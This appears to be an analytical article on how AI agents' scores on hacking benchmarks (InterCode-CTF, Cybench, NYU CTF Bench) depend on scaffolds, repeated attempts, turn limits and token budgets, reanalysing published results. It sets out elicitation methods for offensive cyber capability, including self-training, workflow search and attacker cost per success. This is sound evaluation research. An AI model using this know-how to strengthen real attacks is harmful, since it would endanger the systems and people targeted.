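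The evidence for this is strong for GPT-4o, which went from 26 flags to 71 in the same number of turns. It is weaker for the earlier studies. Google DeepMind had tested Gemini Ultra 1.0, and the Palisade team didn't run any Gemini model. Yang and colleagues had tested GPT-4, which the Palisade team reran only with the baseline scaffold. The gap between 95% and the earlier 29% and 40% therefore reflects both better scaffolds and newer models. The older models could probably have done better than their published scores, but the paper doesn't measure by how much.

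Looking back in 2025, Petrov and Volkov more carefully cited 92% instead of 95%, the score with GPT-4o doing all the work, including the planning. But they compared it with 40% "with GPT-4o", when the model that scored 40% in 2023 was GPT-4. This error makes the two figures look like results for the same model.

The team's other main conclusion is that language models have "surpassed the high school level" in offensive cybersecurity. It would be safer to say that the agent solved nearly all of a set of challenges written for high-school students. The paper doesn't include any students' scores, and a contest for teenagers attracts both beginners and some very good players.

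### Later runs

Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* repeated the 95% figure and credited it to a "straightforward prompting strategy". Hack The Box had an interest in the result, since it runs hacking contests and organised one with Palisade in March 2025. Petrov and Volkov presented the result alongside Naptime as evidence that evaluators had underestimated AI systems.

No other team appears to have published a rerun of the same agent with the same models on the same 85 challenges. The closest test is one from February 2026 in the documentation for *InterCode* in Inspect Evals. Its agent is also simple, with Bash and Python tools and a prompt to reason about each action. It attempted each of 78 challenges once, with up to three flag submissions and 50 messages per attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.6% and GPT-5.1 solved 89.7%. Gemini 3 Pro has no score because many of its runs hadn't finished after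 40 minutes.

With so few challenges, neither score is clearly different from 95%. The test therefore supports the claim that a plain agent can solve nearly all of InterCode-CTF. It can't confirm that GPT-4o could do this in 2024, because both models are more than a year newer and the set of challenges isn't quite the same. The Palisade agent had already solved 89% in its single-attempt run, so the newer models gained little or nothing, as one would expect on a saturated benchmark.

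The loop has become a standard part of testing software. *ReAct Agent*, a page in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, uses a simple CTF agent as its example. If the tester allows more than one attempt, the model in the institute's version, unlike in Palisade's, continues in the same session after a wrong answer, with its earlier mistakes still in the record.

A plain loop doesn't produce high scores with every model. The two open-weight models that Seah and colleagues tested had best average scores of 67.5% and 56.5%, well below the 83% that GPT-4o reached with ReAct in a single attempt, though on a slightly different set of challenges. InterCode-CTF can therefore still distinguish between weaker models, although it is no longer very useful for assessing the strongest ones.

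## Was it the model, the scaffold or the number of attempts?

In a summary on its website, Palisade Research attributes the earlier low scores on InterCode-CTF to "the lack of effective elicitation strategies". Elicitation covers the scaffold and the number of attempts but not the choice of model, and the 95% result differs from the earlier ones in all three, as well as in the set of challenges. Turtayev and colleagues ran GPT-4o in both the old and the new scaffold on the same 85 challenges, and published enough intermediate results to estimate the separate contributions for that model. The scaffold mattered most for GPT-4o, but the results provide much less evidence about models that ran in only one of the scaffolds, or in neither.

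### GPT-4o in both scaffolds

The old scaffold is the 2023 design, with ten turns and a short memory. The team let two models try every challenge ten times to see how much of a low score was bad luck.

| Model, old scaffold | Solved in one attempt (of 85) | Solved in ten attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 43 | 17 |
| o1-preview | 49 | not run, because of the cost | – |

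With the new ReAct&Plan scaffold, GPT-4o solved 79 challenges in five attempts when it wrote the plan as well as the thoughts and commands. Allowing ten attempts had alone raised the total by 17, from 26 to 43. The better scaffold raised it by another 36 with half as many attempts.

The old scaffold had more attempts, so the gap would probably have been at least as wide with ten attempts each. However, the new scaffold could issue more commands, with 150 across five attempts of 30 turns, against 100 for the old one. The simpler ReAct agent's results largely remove the objection that the extra commands explain the gap. That agent had ten turns per attempt in its first run, and the paper mentions no other limit for its five-attempt run. With up to 50 commands per challenge, it solved 76 challenges, 33 more than the old scaffold solved with 100.

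How much credit each change gets depends on which comes first. Starting again from 26 solved challenges, switching GPT-4o to ReAct with a single attempt raises the total to 71, a gain of 45, and allowing five attempts then adds only 5. Extra attempts seem less useful in this order mainly because few challenges are left to solve. With the old scaffold, GPT-4o left 59 challenges unsolved after one attempt and solved 17 of them (29%) with further attempts. With ReAct, it left 14 unsolved and then solved 5 (36%).

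Averaging over both orders avoids having to choose one. In game theory this average is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among those who produced it:

- scaffold: ½ × (45 + 33) = 39 challenges
- attempts: ½ × (17 + 5) = 11 challenges

Together they make up the whole rise from 26 to 76. The share for attempts would be slightly larger if ReAct had also had ten. (The paper's conclusion mentions a ReAct agent with ten attempts, but the results include only one with five.)

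The published figures also allow a route from GPT-4's score to the record, with one or two changes at a time.

| Change | Solved (of 85) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, old scaffold, one attempt | 40 | |
| GPT-4o replaces GPT-4 | 26 | −14 |
| ReAct loop and repaired scaffold | 71 | +45 |
| Five attempts | 76 | +5 |
| A plan by GPT-4o, and 30 turns | 79 | +3 |
| o1-preview writes the plan | 81 | +2 |

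On this route, the two changes of model reduced the number of challenges solved by a net 12. The record therefore can't be explained by a newer model that was better in any scaffold. The drop doesn't show that GPT-4o is worse at hacking than GPT-4, because nobody has reported GPT-4's score in the new scaffold.

### A small model in a good scaffold

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, solved 71 challenges in the new scaffold with five attempts. The much stronger o1-preview had solved 49 in the old scaffold with one attempt. Because the number of attempts also differed, these results don't show that the scaffold matters more than the model.

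The difference in attempts probably explains less than half of the gap. To reach 71, o1-preview would have needed to solve 22 of the 36 challenges it had missed, or 61%. With ten attempts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each solved only 29% of the challenges they had missed. At that rate, o1-preview would have solved about 59 in total.

The planner's effect is harder to allow for, because o1-preview wrote the plans for GPT-4o-mini and so contributed to both of the results being compared. GPT-4o solved two more challenges with a plan by o1-preview than with its own, but a weaker model might benefit more from a better plan. The plan is added just before the twelfth turn, though, so it can't have helped with anything that GPT-4o-mini solved earlier. The paper doesn't report how many of the 71 took longer than that. It also has no result for GPT-4o-mini with its own plan, with a single attempt or in the old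 scaffold, and none for o1-preview as the main model in the new one. A fair comparison of model and scaffold would need those runs.

Zhuo and colleagues did the reverse, keeping one scaffold, EnIGMA+, and changing the model. Each model made one attempt at each of 91 challenges and always chose the most likely next piece of text, which removes most of the luck. Three sizes of Qwen3, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 42%, 60% and 66%. The largest solved 22 more challenges than the smallest, close to the gap of 23 between GPT-4o and o1-preview in Palisade's old scaffold. Both gaps are about half of the 45 challenges that ReAct and the repairs added for GPT-4o.

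But including a weak enough model can make the model's share of the credit almost as large as one likes. One 7-billion-parameter model in the same study solved none of the challenges before it was trained on imitation CTF sessions and 46% of them afterwards. If the earlier version is the starting point, the model explains nearly all of the improvement. Any division of credit between model and scaffold therefore holds only for the models and scaffolds compared.

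### Removing one part at a time

Turtayev and colleagues ran an ablation study to find out which parts of the new scaffold mattered. They changed one part of the best agent at a time and counted how many challenges it still solved. Every version had five attempts.

| Change to the best agent | Solved (of 85) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | |
| GPT-4o-mini writes the thoughts and commands | 71 | 10 |
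| The old way of reading commands, without structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No plan | 78 | 3 |
| No additional programs or packages | 78 | 3 |
| Commands stop after ten seconds instead of five minutes | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 79 | 2 |

No single change reduces the number of challenges solved by more than ten, and switching to a weaker model reduces it the most. Structured output is the only part of the scaffold that has a clear effect.

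The other five losses are small enough to be chance. McNemar's test, which Dhakal and colleagues use to compare agents, counts only the challenges that one agent solved and the other didn't, and checks whether coin tosses could plausibly have produced the split. The smallest split that is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, using the exact version of the test, is six challenges to none, so a net loss of two, three or four can't be significant. The loss of ten is significant however the solved challenges overlap. The loss of eight is significant unless the changed agent solved at least three of the four challenges that the full agent failed.

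The small losses may also be inflated, because the team chose its best agent for the ablation, and the best of several noisy scores usually includes some good luck. On a second run, the unchanged agent might have solved 79 tasks, and each of the three losses of three tasks would then shrink to one.

The table also doesn't test several parts separately. Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement, but no row removes the written thoughts, and no row restores the five-exchange history or the 500-character outputs. The effect of allowing only one attempt appears in the team's main results, where it lowers the number of solved challenges from 81 to 76. The row for ten turns may remove two parts at once, because if the plan still came before the twelfth turn, an agent with only ten turns never received it. Its 77 would then be a near repeat of the ReAct agent's 76.

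The losses from the old command reading, the shorter turn limit, the missing plan, the missing programs and the shorter time limit add up to 21 challenges. But GPT-4o solved 43 challenges in the old scaffold, 38 fewer than the best agent, even with twice as many attempts. Some of the remaining gap of 17 must come from parts that the ablation didn't change, and some may be luck. The rest could come from parts that substitute for each other.

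Suppose an agent needs a password that it found several turns earlier. A full history lets it look the password up, and a generous turn limit lets it find the password again. If the scaffold has both, removing only one changes nothing, so the ablation gives each a value of zero, even though removing both loses the flag. The Shapley value would split the credit equally between them. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) likewise reports that removing one agent from a team and rerunning the system became a less reliable guide to that agent's contribution when the others could rebuild it.

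Repeated attempts can compensate for almost anything else an agent lacks. Suppose an agent solves a challenge 60% of the time with a tool and 40% of the time without it. With one attempt, the tool adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. With five, it adds only seven, because the chance of at least one success is 99% with the tool and 92% without it. Every row of the ablation used five attempts, so the table probably understates how much each part would help an agent with only one.

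Parts can also depend on each other, and then removing them one at a time overstates their value. If a flag requires both a special program and enough time to run it, removing either loses the flag, so the ablation counts the same flag twice.

The full remedy is to test every combination of parts. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common scaffold parts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, which means asking the model to evaluate its own last step. The tasks were general-knowledge questions and school mathematics, not hacking, but the results include a clearly misleading ablation. On the knowledge questions, a small Llama model scored 0.177 out of 1 with all five parts and 0.181 without reflection, so reflection looks harmless. But adding reflection to an agent that had only tools lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193. With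 a larger Llama model, the same addition raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, although that result comes from a single run.

Liu's data also offer some support for simple ablations. On the knowledge questions, adding up a fixed value for each part accounted for 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations, so parts needn't always interact strongly. Much of that fit probably comes from tool use, which contributed far more than the other four parts.

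A complete test of the Palisade scaffold would cover all 128 combinations of its seven parts (written thoughts, history, structured output, programs, time limit, turn limit and plan). With five attempts at each of 85 challenges, that would take 54,400 runs. A smaller check would add each part by itself to the old scaffold. Parts that substitute for each other look most valuable when added alone and least valuable when removed from the full scaffold, so comparing the two sets of results would show where the simple ablation goes wrong.

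### Fifteen missing challenges

Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 of the 100 challenges before they started. Twelve needed internet resources that no longer existed, two required the model to look at images, and one relied on a website that had changed and no longer matched the stored flag. Four came from general skills, four from cryptography, three each from forensics and binary exploitation, and one from reverse engineering.

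Leaving out impossible challenges is reasonable, but it raises scores. GPT-4's 40 flags were 40% of the full set in 2023 and 47% of the smaller set in Palisade's rerun. The smaller set therefore accounts for seven of the 55 percentage points between the original score and the record.

The comparison with EnIGMA, which solved 72 of all 100 challenges, needs the same correction. EnIGMA solved 72 of the remaining 85 if it solved none of the 15 dropped challenges, and 57 if it solved all 15. Palisade's agent solved 81 of the 85, so it leads by between 9 and 24 challenges. The lead is probably closer to 9, because a lead of 24 would require EnIGMA to have solved the image challenges and the one with the outdated flag. Palisade's agent would also stay ahead if all 15 counted as failures, with 81 of 100. With only one attempt, it solved 76 of the 85, 4 to 19 more than EnIGMA.

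These comparisons don't show that Palisade's scaffold is better than EnIGMA's, because the team didn't run GPT-4o in EnIGMA's scaffold. Dhakal and colleagues avoid this problem in their later work on plain agents by using GPT-5 throughout and changing only the agent around it.

Other teams have used still other versions of the benchmark. For its report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google tested its models on 76 of the challenges. Zhuo and colleagues could set up 91, and the Inspect Evals version of *InterCode* uses 78, according to its documentation.

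| Test | Left out | Kept | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| EnIGMA | 0 | 100 | 72 |
| Gemini Ultra 1.0, Google DeepMind | 19 | 81 | 24 |
| ReAct&Plan, five attempts | 15 | 85 | 81 |
| Qwen3-32B after training, Zhuo and colleagues | 9 | 91 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 76 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Inspect Evals | 22 | 78 | 73 |

The number left out in DeepMind's test takes some checking. Turtayev and colleagues write that DeepMind excluded all 15 challenges on their own list and seven more. That would make 22 exclusions and leave 78 challenges, but DeepMind's score is out of 81. The documentation in Inspect Evals lists the exclusions one by one, and its list resolves the difference. DeepMind left out Palisade's twelve internet challenges and the additional seven, which makes 19 and leaves 81. It kept the two image challenges and the one with the outdated flag, so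 Palisade's statement is wrong by three. (The 26 exclusions in DeepMind's appendix would leave 74, which doesn't match the published score either.)

With the lists corrected, the two tests share 78 challenges. Gemini Ultra 1.0 solved between 21 and 24 of those, depending on how it did on the three challenges that only DeepMind kept. Palisade's agent solved at least 74, since it failed only four challenges in total. The scores on the shared challenges are 27–31% for Gemini and 95–100% for Palisade's agent, so the choice of challenges explains almost none of the gap.

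### DeepMind's 29%

The gap between DeepMind's 29% and Palisade's 95% still combines the effects of a different scaffold, a different model and Palisade's five attempts. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) reports that DeepMind tested three tiers of Gemini and that the best result was 24 solved challenges.

GPT-4o's results make it plausible that the scaffold lowered Gemini's score. GPT-4o solved 31% of the challenges in one attempt with the old scaffold, almost the same as Gemini Ultra, and ReAct then more than doubled its score. But a low score can also come from a weak model. The smallest Qwen3 model solved only 42% in EnIGMA+, a scaffold with purpose-built tools, so a score of about 30% fits both explanations. As a third explanation, Turtayev and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models may have seen some of the challenges in training, which would have given them an advantage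 over Gemini.

Google's later result doesn't separate the causes either. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 challenges in what Google calls a simple harness, which prompts the model to think about its plans and adjust them, and lets it run Bash commands and Python scripts. Each challenge got between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on difficulty, and counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The result supports Palisade's view that a simple agent is enough for this benchmark, but the model had also changed, from Gemini Ultra 1.0 to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

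The direct test would be to run Gemini Ultra 1.0 in a ReAct scaffold on the 78 shared challenges. The maintainers of Inspect Evals report that they couldn't reproduce even the original score, because Google has retired the Gemini 1.0 models.

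## How much do more attempts, turns and tokens add?

Evaluators usually fix the number of attempts and turns before they test a model, but an attacker can keep adding more. Wei and colleagues used eight hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, to raise their agent's success rate on InterCode-CTF from 58% of challenges to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. The computing time cost less than $36.

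The agent combined the scaffold from NYU CTF Bench with the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct and had 20 turns per attempt. Its pass@1 was 58% on the 36 challenges that the team had set aside for testing. The agent got no help from people or stronger models, so any improvement had to come from the model and its own experience in the container. The team compared five ways of spending the money.

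| Method | What changes | What eight GPU-hours pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The agent starts again in a clean container | 33 attempts |
| More turns | Each attempt can run longer | 5 attempts of 50 turns |
| Prompt refinement | The model reads its last failed run and adds advice to the next prompt | 15 attempts |
| Self-training | The model trains on its own successful runs | The training and up to 3 attempts |
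| Workflow search | The model rewrites part of the scaffold and tests the new version | At most 3 rounds of search |

Self-training and workflow search use computing power before an attack, and the other methods use it during one.

### Repeated attempts and refined prompts

The agent solved about 21 of the 36 challenges (58%) with one attempt, an average of 27.1 (75%) with five, and 29.0 (81%) with ten. Ten plain attempts therefore nearly match the headline gain. The second attempt added 3.6 solved challenges, and the tenth added only 0.3.

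Wei and colleagues describe these diminishing returns with a formula from earlier research:

pass@k ≈ exp(a · k^−b)

As attempts increase, the exponent approaches zero because a is negative and b is positive, so the success rate climbs towards 100%, more and more slowly. (The paper prints b as negative, which would make success fall with more attempts.) The values a = −0.54 and b = 0.40 match the results for one and ten attempts. With them, the formula predicts 75.2% for five attempts, and the measured rate is 75.4%.

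The real curve may level off below 100%, because a few of the challenges the team kept may have been impossible however often the agent tried. The team excluded seven challenges because their servers no longer worked, while Turtayev and colleagues excluded twelve that needed missing internet resources.

Prompt refinement gained the most. After each failure, the model briefly explains what went wrong and lists one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffold adds this advice to the next prompt. After ten rounds, 6.7 challenges remained unsolved, compared with 7.0 after ten plain attempts. The lead was less than one challenge in every round, which is small enough to be noise. The same budget also covers only 15 refined attempts, compared with 33 plain ones.

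Wei and colleagues still reasonably warn that pass@k isn't an upper limit on what an attacker could do by learning from each failure, because it covers only independent attempts.

### More turns and agents stuck in loops

The team also tried turn limits of 10, 20 and 30 on three benchmarks. The table gives the average number of challenges solved in one attempt.

| Benchmark | 10 turns | 20 turns | 30 turns |
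|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (36 test challenges) | 17.3 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| NYU CTF Bench (200) | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Cybench (40) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The 19.8 for InterCode-CTF is 55%, compared with 58% in the baseline, which gives an idea of how much results vary between sets of runs. The agent's success rate stopped improving at 40 turns in a separate test of InterCode-CTF with limits from 20 to 80.

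Raising the turn limit from 10 to 30 on NYU CTF Bench let the agent solve fewer than two more challenges. Failures from running out of turns fell from 131 to about 73, but many runs that no longer hit the limit failed in another way. Replies that the scaffold couldn't read caused about 61 failures, up from 14, and sessions that outgrew the model's context window caused about 32, up from 13. Part of the plateau may therefore come from the scaffold, since shortening old messages would have left more room for new ones.

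Other runs got stuck in a loop. In one run with a 60-turn limit, the agent started repeating the same message on turn five and continued until the turns ran out. More turns probably don't help because each repetition adds another copy of the failed idea to the history, and language models tend to continue patterns. A fresh attempt starts without that history.

Starting again doesn't always help, though. Wei and colleagues classified the challenges that remained unsolved after every attempt. The number with unreadable replies fell from 2.4 after one attempt to 0.1 after ten, while the number with loops fell only from 0.9 to 0.8. The agent seems to have got stuck in a loop on roughly one challenge nearly every time.

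In the joint test by government AI institutes, Seah and colleagues found loops in two other open-weight models. The agent made exactly the same tool call on at least three consecutive turns in 28.9% of runs with Model E and 12.4% with Model F. The institutes limited each run to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Doubling this limit to 5 million barely changed Model E's score, even though the model had hit the original limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs. Both models had reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

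These models had more to gain from extra attempts. Each model attempted 79 InterCode-CTF challenges ten times each. Model E solved 39 of the challenges on some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45.

### Self-training and workflow search

For self-training, Wei and colleagues ran the agent once on each of the 54 development challenges. They then trained one version of the model on the 33 successful runs for five passes and another for ten. They report that the five-pass version beat the original model on the test challenges across different numbers of attempts. By their failure counts, however, the trained model did slightly worse on single attempts, failing 16.8 of the 36 challenges on average, compared with 16.2 for the original.

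The ten-pass version did better on its first attempt at the development challenges, but worse than the other versions when it had many attempts. Its solutions had become less varied, and it got stuck in loops on 1.8 test challenges per run instead of 0.9. More attempts only help if they differ, so training that makes a model more consistent can lower its pass@k.

In workflow search, the model rewrites the code that decides what happens on each turn. The team scored every version on the development challenges, and the model used the scores to propose the next one. After two rounds, the number of test challenges the agent failed fell from 16.2 to 13.2, and after nine rounds it was 13.4. The new workflow eliminated unreadable replies, which had caused 2.9 failures per run. Turtayev and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by hand by switching to structured output.

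The improvement raised the single-attempt success rate from 55% to 63%, a larger gain than increasing the turns from 20 to 30. The search was noisy, though, because the model could judge each change only by the success rate on 54 challenges.

### Settings in earlier evaluations

Wei and colleagues also compared how earlier evaluations handled attempts and turns.

| Evaluation | Repeated attempts | Range of turn limits tested |
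|---|---|---|
| InterCode, 2023 | No | 1 to 10 |
| NYU CTF Bench, 2024 | 5 | None |
| Cybench, 2024 | 3 | None |
| EnIGMA, 2024 | No | None |
| UK and US government institutes' test of o1, 2024 | 10 | 1 to 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, 2025 | 30 | None |
| o3 and o4-mini system card, 2025 | 12 | None |

Of the seven tests compared, only the institutes' test of o1 varied both settings, and none let the agent refine its prompts, train itself or rewrite its scaffold. The comparison leaves out Turtayev and colleagues, who also varied both. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise both settings until the score stops improving, and publish the evidence that it has stopped.

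### Targets that don't reset

Retrying works well on CTF challenges because the flag shows immediately whether an attempt succeeded, and each new attempt starts from the same clean container.

Some real attacks share these features. For example, an attacker with a stolen list of scrambled passwords can test guesses against it on their own computer. Wei and colleagues call such environments non-stateful, because the target keeps no record of failed attempts. In a stateful environment, failures have lasting effects. A website may lock the account or block the attacker's address, and a defender who notices the attempt may fix the weakness.

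Pass@k overstates an attacker's chances against a target of this kind. Suppose that an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, and that each failure has a 50% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the agent out. To reach a second attempt, the agent must fail and also escape notice, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Its chance of success within five attempts is

0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³ + 0.35⁴) ≈ 46%

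An agent that succeeds on 30% of single attempts has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If every failure ended the attack, its chance of success would be 30%, which is its pass@1. Wei and colleagues therefore use pass@1 for stateful environments and pass@k for the rest.

Pass@1 can also be too low, because attackers can gather information about a target, build a copy and practise on it before attacking the original. Self-training and workflow search matter most here, since they improve the agent before its only attempt. Repeated attempts also help an attacker who doesn't care which of many similar systems they break into, since they can fail on one and move to the next.

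### Token budgets in 2026

Qwen's plateau at 40 turns doesn't apply to the strongest recent models. Most of the 2026 tests limit tokens instead of turns, and the total includes the history that the scaffold sends back to the model every turn. An agent with a history of 100,000 tokens therefore uses 10 million tokens in 100 turns, even if it writes very little.

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published tests of models released through November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run on its private cyber tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained too, but less than newer ones.

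Both organisations used scaffolds that let the models keep track of long sessions within a limited context window. AISI's scaffold used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a session. AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the models, but the scaffold alone can't explain it, because models with the same type of scaffold benefited to different degrees.

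Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. Each further gain of that size therefore takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five runs at each of 70 challenges would cost about $3,500 per model.

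Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a tiny budget, this cost is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra money mostly prolongs runs that will fail anyway. An attack is cheapest at the budget where cost per success is lowest, though a patient or wealthy attacker might spend well beyond that.

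*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger analysis that covers seven benchmarks, including 71 of AISI's CTF challenges. Ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), attempted each challenge five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. No model's performance plateaued.

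McFadyen and colleagues say a model has plateaued if its success rate rises by less than 0.3 percentage points when the budget doubles from 25 million to 50 million tokens, which is equivalent to less than one point per tenfold increase. With five runs at each of 71 challenges, two successes during that doubling, out of 355 runs, are enough to count as continued growth. The result shows that the curves weren't completely flat at 50 million tokens, but it doesn't show that a larger budget would add many more successes.

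The newer models solved more of the CTF challenges, especially hard ones. They also succeeded more consistently and needed fewer tokens on the challenges they could solve. Because these more efficient models also solved challenges that older ones couldn't, large budgets do more than compensate for inefficiency.

Larger token budgets had different effects on other kinds of work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points.

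McFadyen and colleagues also compared spending a fixed token budget on one long attempt with splitting it among several short ones. They did this on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks fairly similar to CTF challenges, but not on the CTF challenges themselves. Splitting 10 million tokens among ten attempts raised the average success rate from 65.7% to 72.0%. The newer models tended to gain less from the split, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with a single long attempt. If the same holds for hacking tasks, repeated attempts will add less for recent models than they did for Qwen.

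AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* explains why tests with small token budgets miss the hardest tasks that agents can solve. Across 78 CTF challenges and 211 software tasks, the tokens needed for a solution grew with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long task, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

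Raising the token budget has a large effect on headline estimates. AISI uses the 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain and probably extrapolated, because AISI gave the length of the longest task in its cyber suite as 12 hours. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research's estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex also rose, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, when the budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

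The best evidence for a public benchmark comes from *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), which ran a plain ReAct agent three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges, with a spending limit of $2.10 per run. It then rescored the same runs, counting only the successes that had cost $0.80 or less. Because this lower limit was applied afterwards, the agent couldn't adapt its behaviour to it.

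| Model | Up to $0.80 per run | Up to $2.10 per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

The extra money helped Claude Opus 4.8 most and GPT-5.5 least, because GPT-5.5 had already solved nearly everything for less than $0.80. Most models levelled off within about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving challenges after more than 800. Its low price made these long runs affordable, which is one reason to compare models by cost as well as by turns.

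More attempts, turns or tokens don't help if a model refuses the task. Claude Fable 5 declined all 117 Cybench runs before using a tool, and Kassianik and colleagues attribute its score of zero to its safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

Extra tokens have also begun to add little for the strongest models on shorter tasks. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest challenges in its own suite with only 2.5 million tokens. Larger budgets still helped on AISI's simulated company networks, where models made further progress up to 100 million tokens.

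## Did harder benchmarks fall the same way?

The best reported score on Cybench, which draws its tasks from professional-level contests, rose from 17.5% to 100% between 2024 and early 2026. On InterCode-CTF, a better scaffold had raised GPT-4o's score from 31% to 84% with one attempt per challenge. No published result shows a single model improving that much on Cybench, where the high scores came with newer models. NYU CTF Bench has fewer published results, and its scores are still low.

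### NYU CTF Bench

Shao and colleagues published the first results on the 200 NYU challenges in June 2024. They gave five models five attempts at each challenge. Their percentages by category work out to 10 solved challenges for GPT-4 and 8 each for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3. The open models Mixtral and LLaMA solved none. GPT-4 solved five of the 51 reverse-engineering challenges but none of the 52 in cryptography.

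The NYU benchmark has no human solve times, and its only measure of difficulty is the number of points, from 1 to 500, that the contest organisers gave each challenge. Zhang and colleagues compared one of the top-rated NYU challenges to a Cybench task that took the first human team 45 minutes to solve, so even the hardest NYU challenges may be much easier than the hardest in Cybench.

Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *D-CIPHER*, tried to raise the scores by replacing the single agent with a team. An "auto-prompter" explores the challenge files and writes the opening prompt. A planner then divides the work into tasks and hands each one to a new executor, which runs the commands. Each executor starts with an empty history and reports back with only a short summary, so the planner's record doesn't fill up with command output. The agents share a budget of $3 per challenge. The scaffold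 counts a challenge as solved if the flag appears anywhere in the session, even if the planner never submits it.

The team also reran the original NYU agent with newer models, and took EnIGMA's scores from the earlier paper.

| Agent | NYU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | NYU, GPT-4o | Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cybench, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NYU agent, rerun | 13.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
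| EnIGMA | 13.5% | 9.5% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| D-CIPHER | 19.0% | 10.5% | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| D-CIPHER without auto-prompter | 22.0% | 9.5% | 20.0% | – |
| D-CIPHER without planner | 14.0% | 9.0% | – | – |

The abstract's scores of 22.0% on NYU CTF Bench and 22.5% on Cybench come from two different versions of D-CIPHER. Choosing the better version for each benchmark after seeing the results slightly inflates the system's reported performance, although the team designed it on a separate set of 55 challenges.

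As with InterCode-CTF, credit for the gains can be divided, here between model and scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, solved 12 of the 200 NYU challenges with the original agent and 13 with D-CIPHER, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26 and 38, respectively. Changing both the model and the scaffold therefore raised the total from 12 to 38. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes could be made, the better model accounts for 19.5 of the 26 additional challenges and the better scaffold for 6.5. With GPT-4o as the weaker model, the split is 15.5 to 10.5, so the model contributed more in both comparisons.

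Another of the team's experiments supports this. When they kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the planner but used the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku for the executors, the score fell from 19% to 13%, the same as the original agent's score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Later scores on the full NYU CTF Bench are scarce. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 14.4% from *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026). In its own tests, six recent models found a median of 86% of the flags in CTFTiny, a smaller benchmark by many of the same people as NYU CTF Bench. Although this isn't a score on the NYU challenges, it suggests that current models would do far better on them than the models of 2024 did.

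### Cybench's first results

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on Cybench's 40 tasks. Each model had one attempt of 15 turns, and the scaffold limited its input to 6,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks, GPT-4o five, and Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview four each. The other four models solved two or three.

The researchers grade each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, and these times predicted the models' results well. At least one model solved 73% of the tasks that had taken people up to 11 minutes, and none solved a task that had taken longer. The hardest task had taken people about 25 hours. Solve times from different contests aren't strictly comparable, however, because the teams differed in number and skill.

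Contamination probably had little effect on these first scores. Except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the most recent training data, the models succeeded almost only on tasks published after their training data ended.

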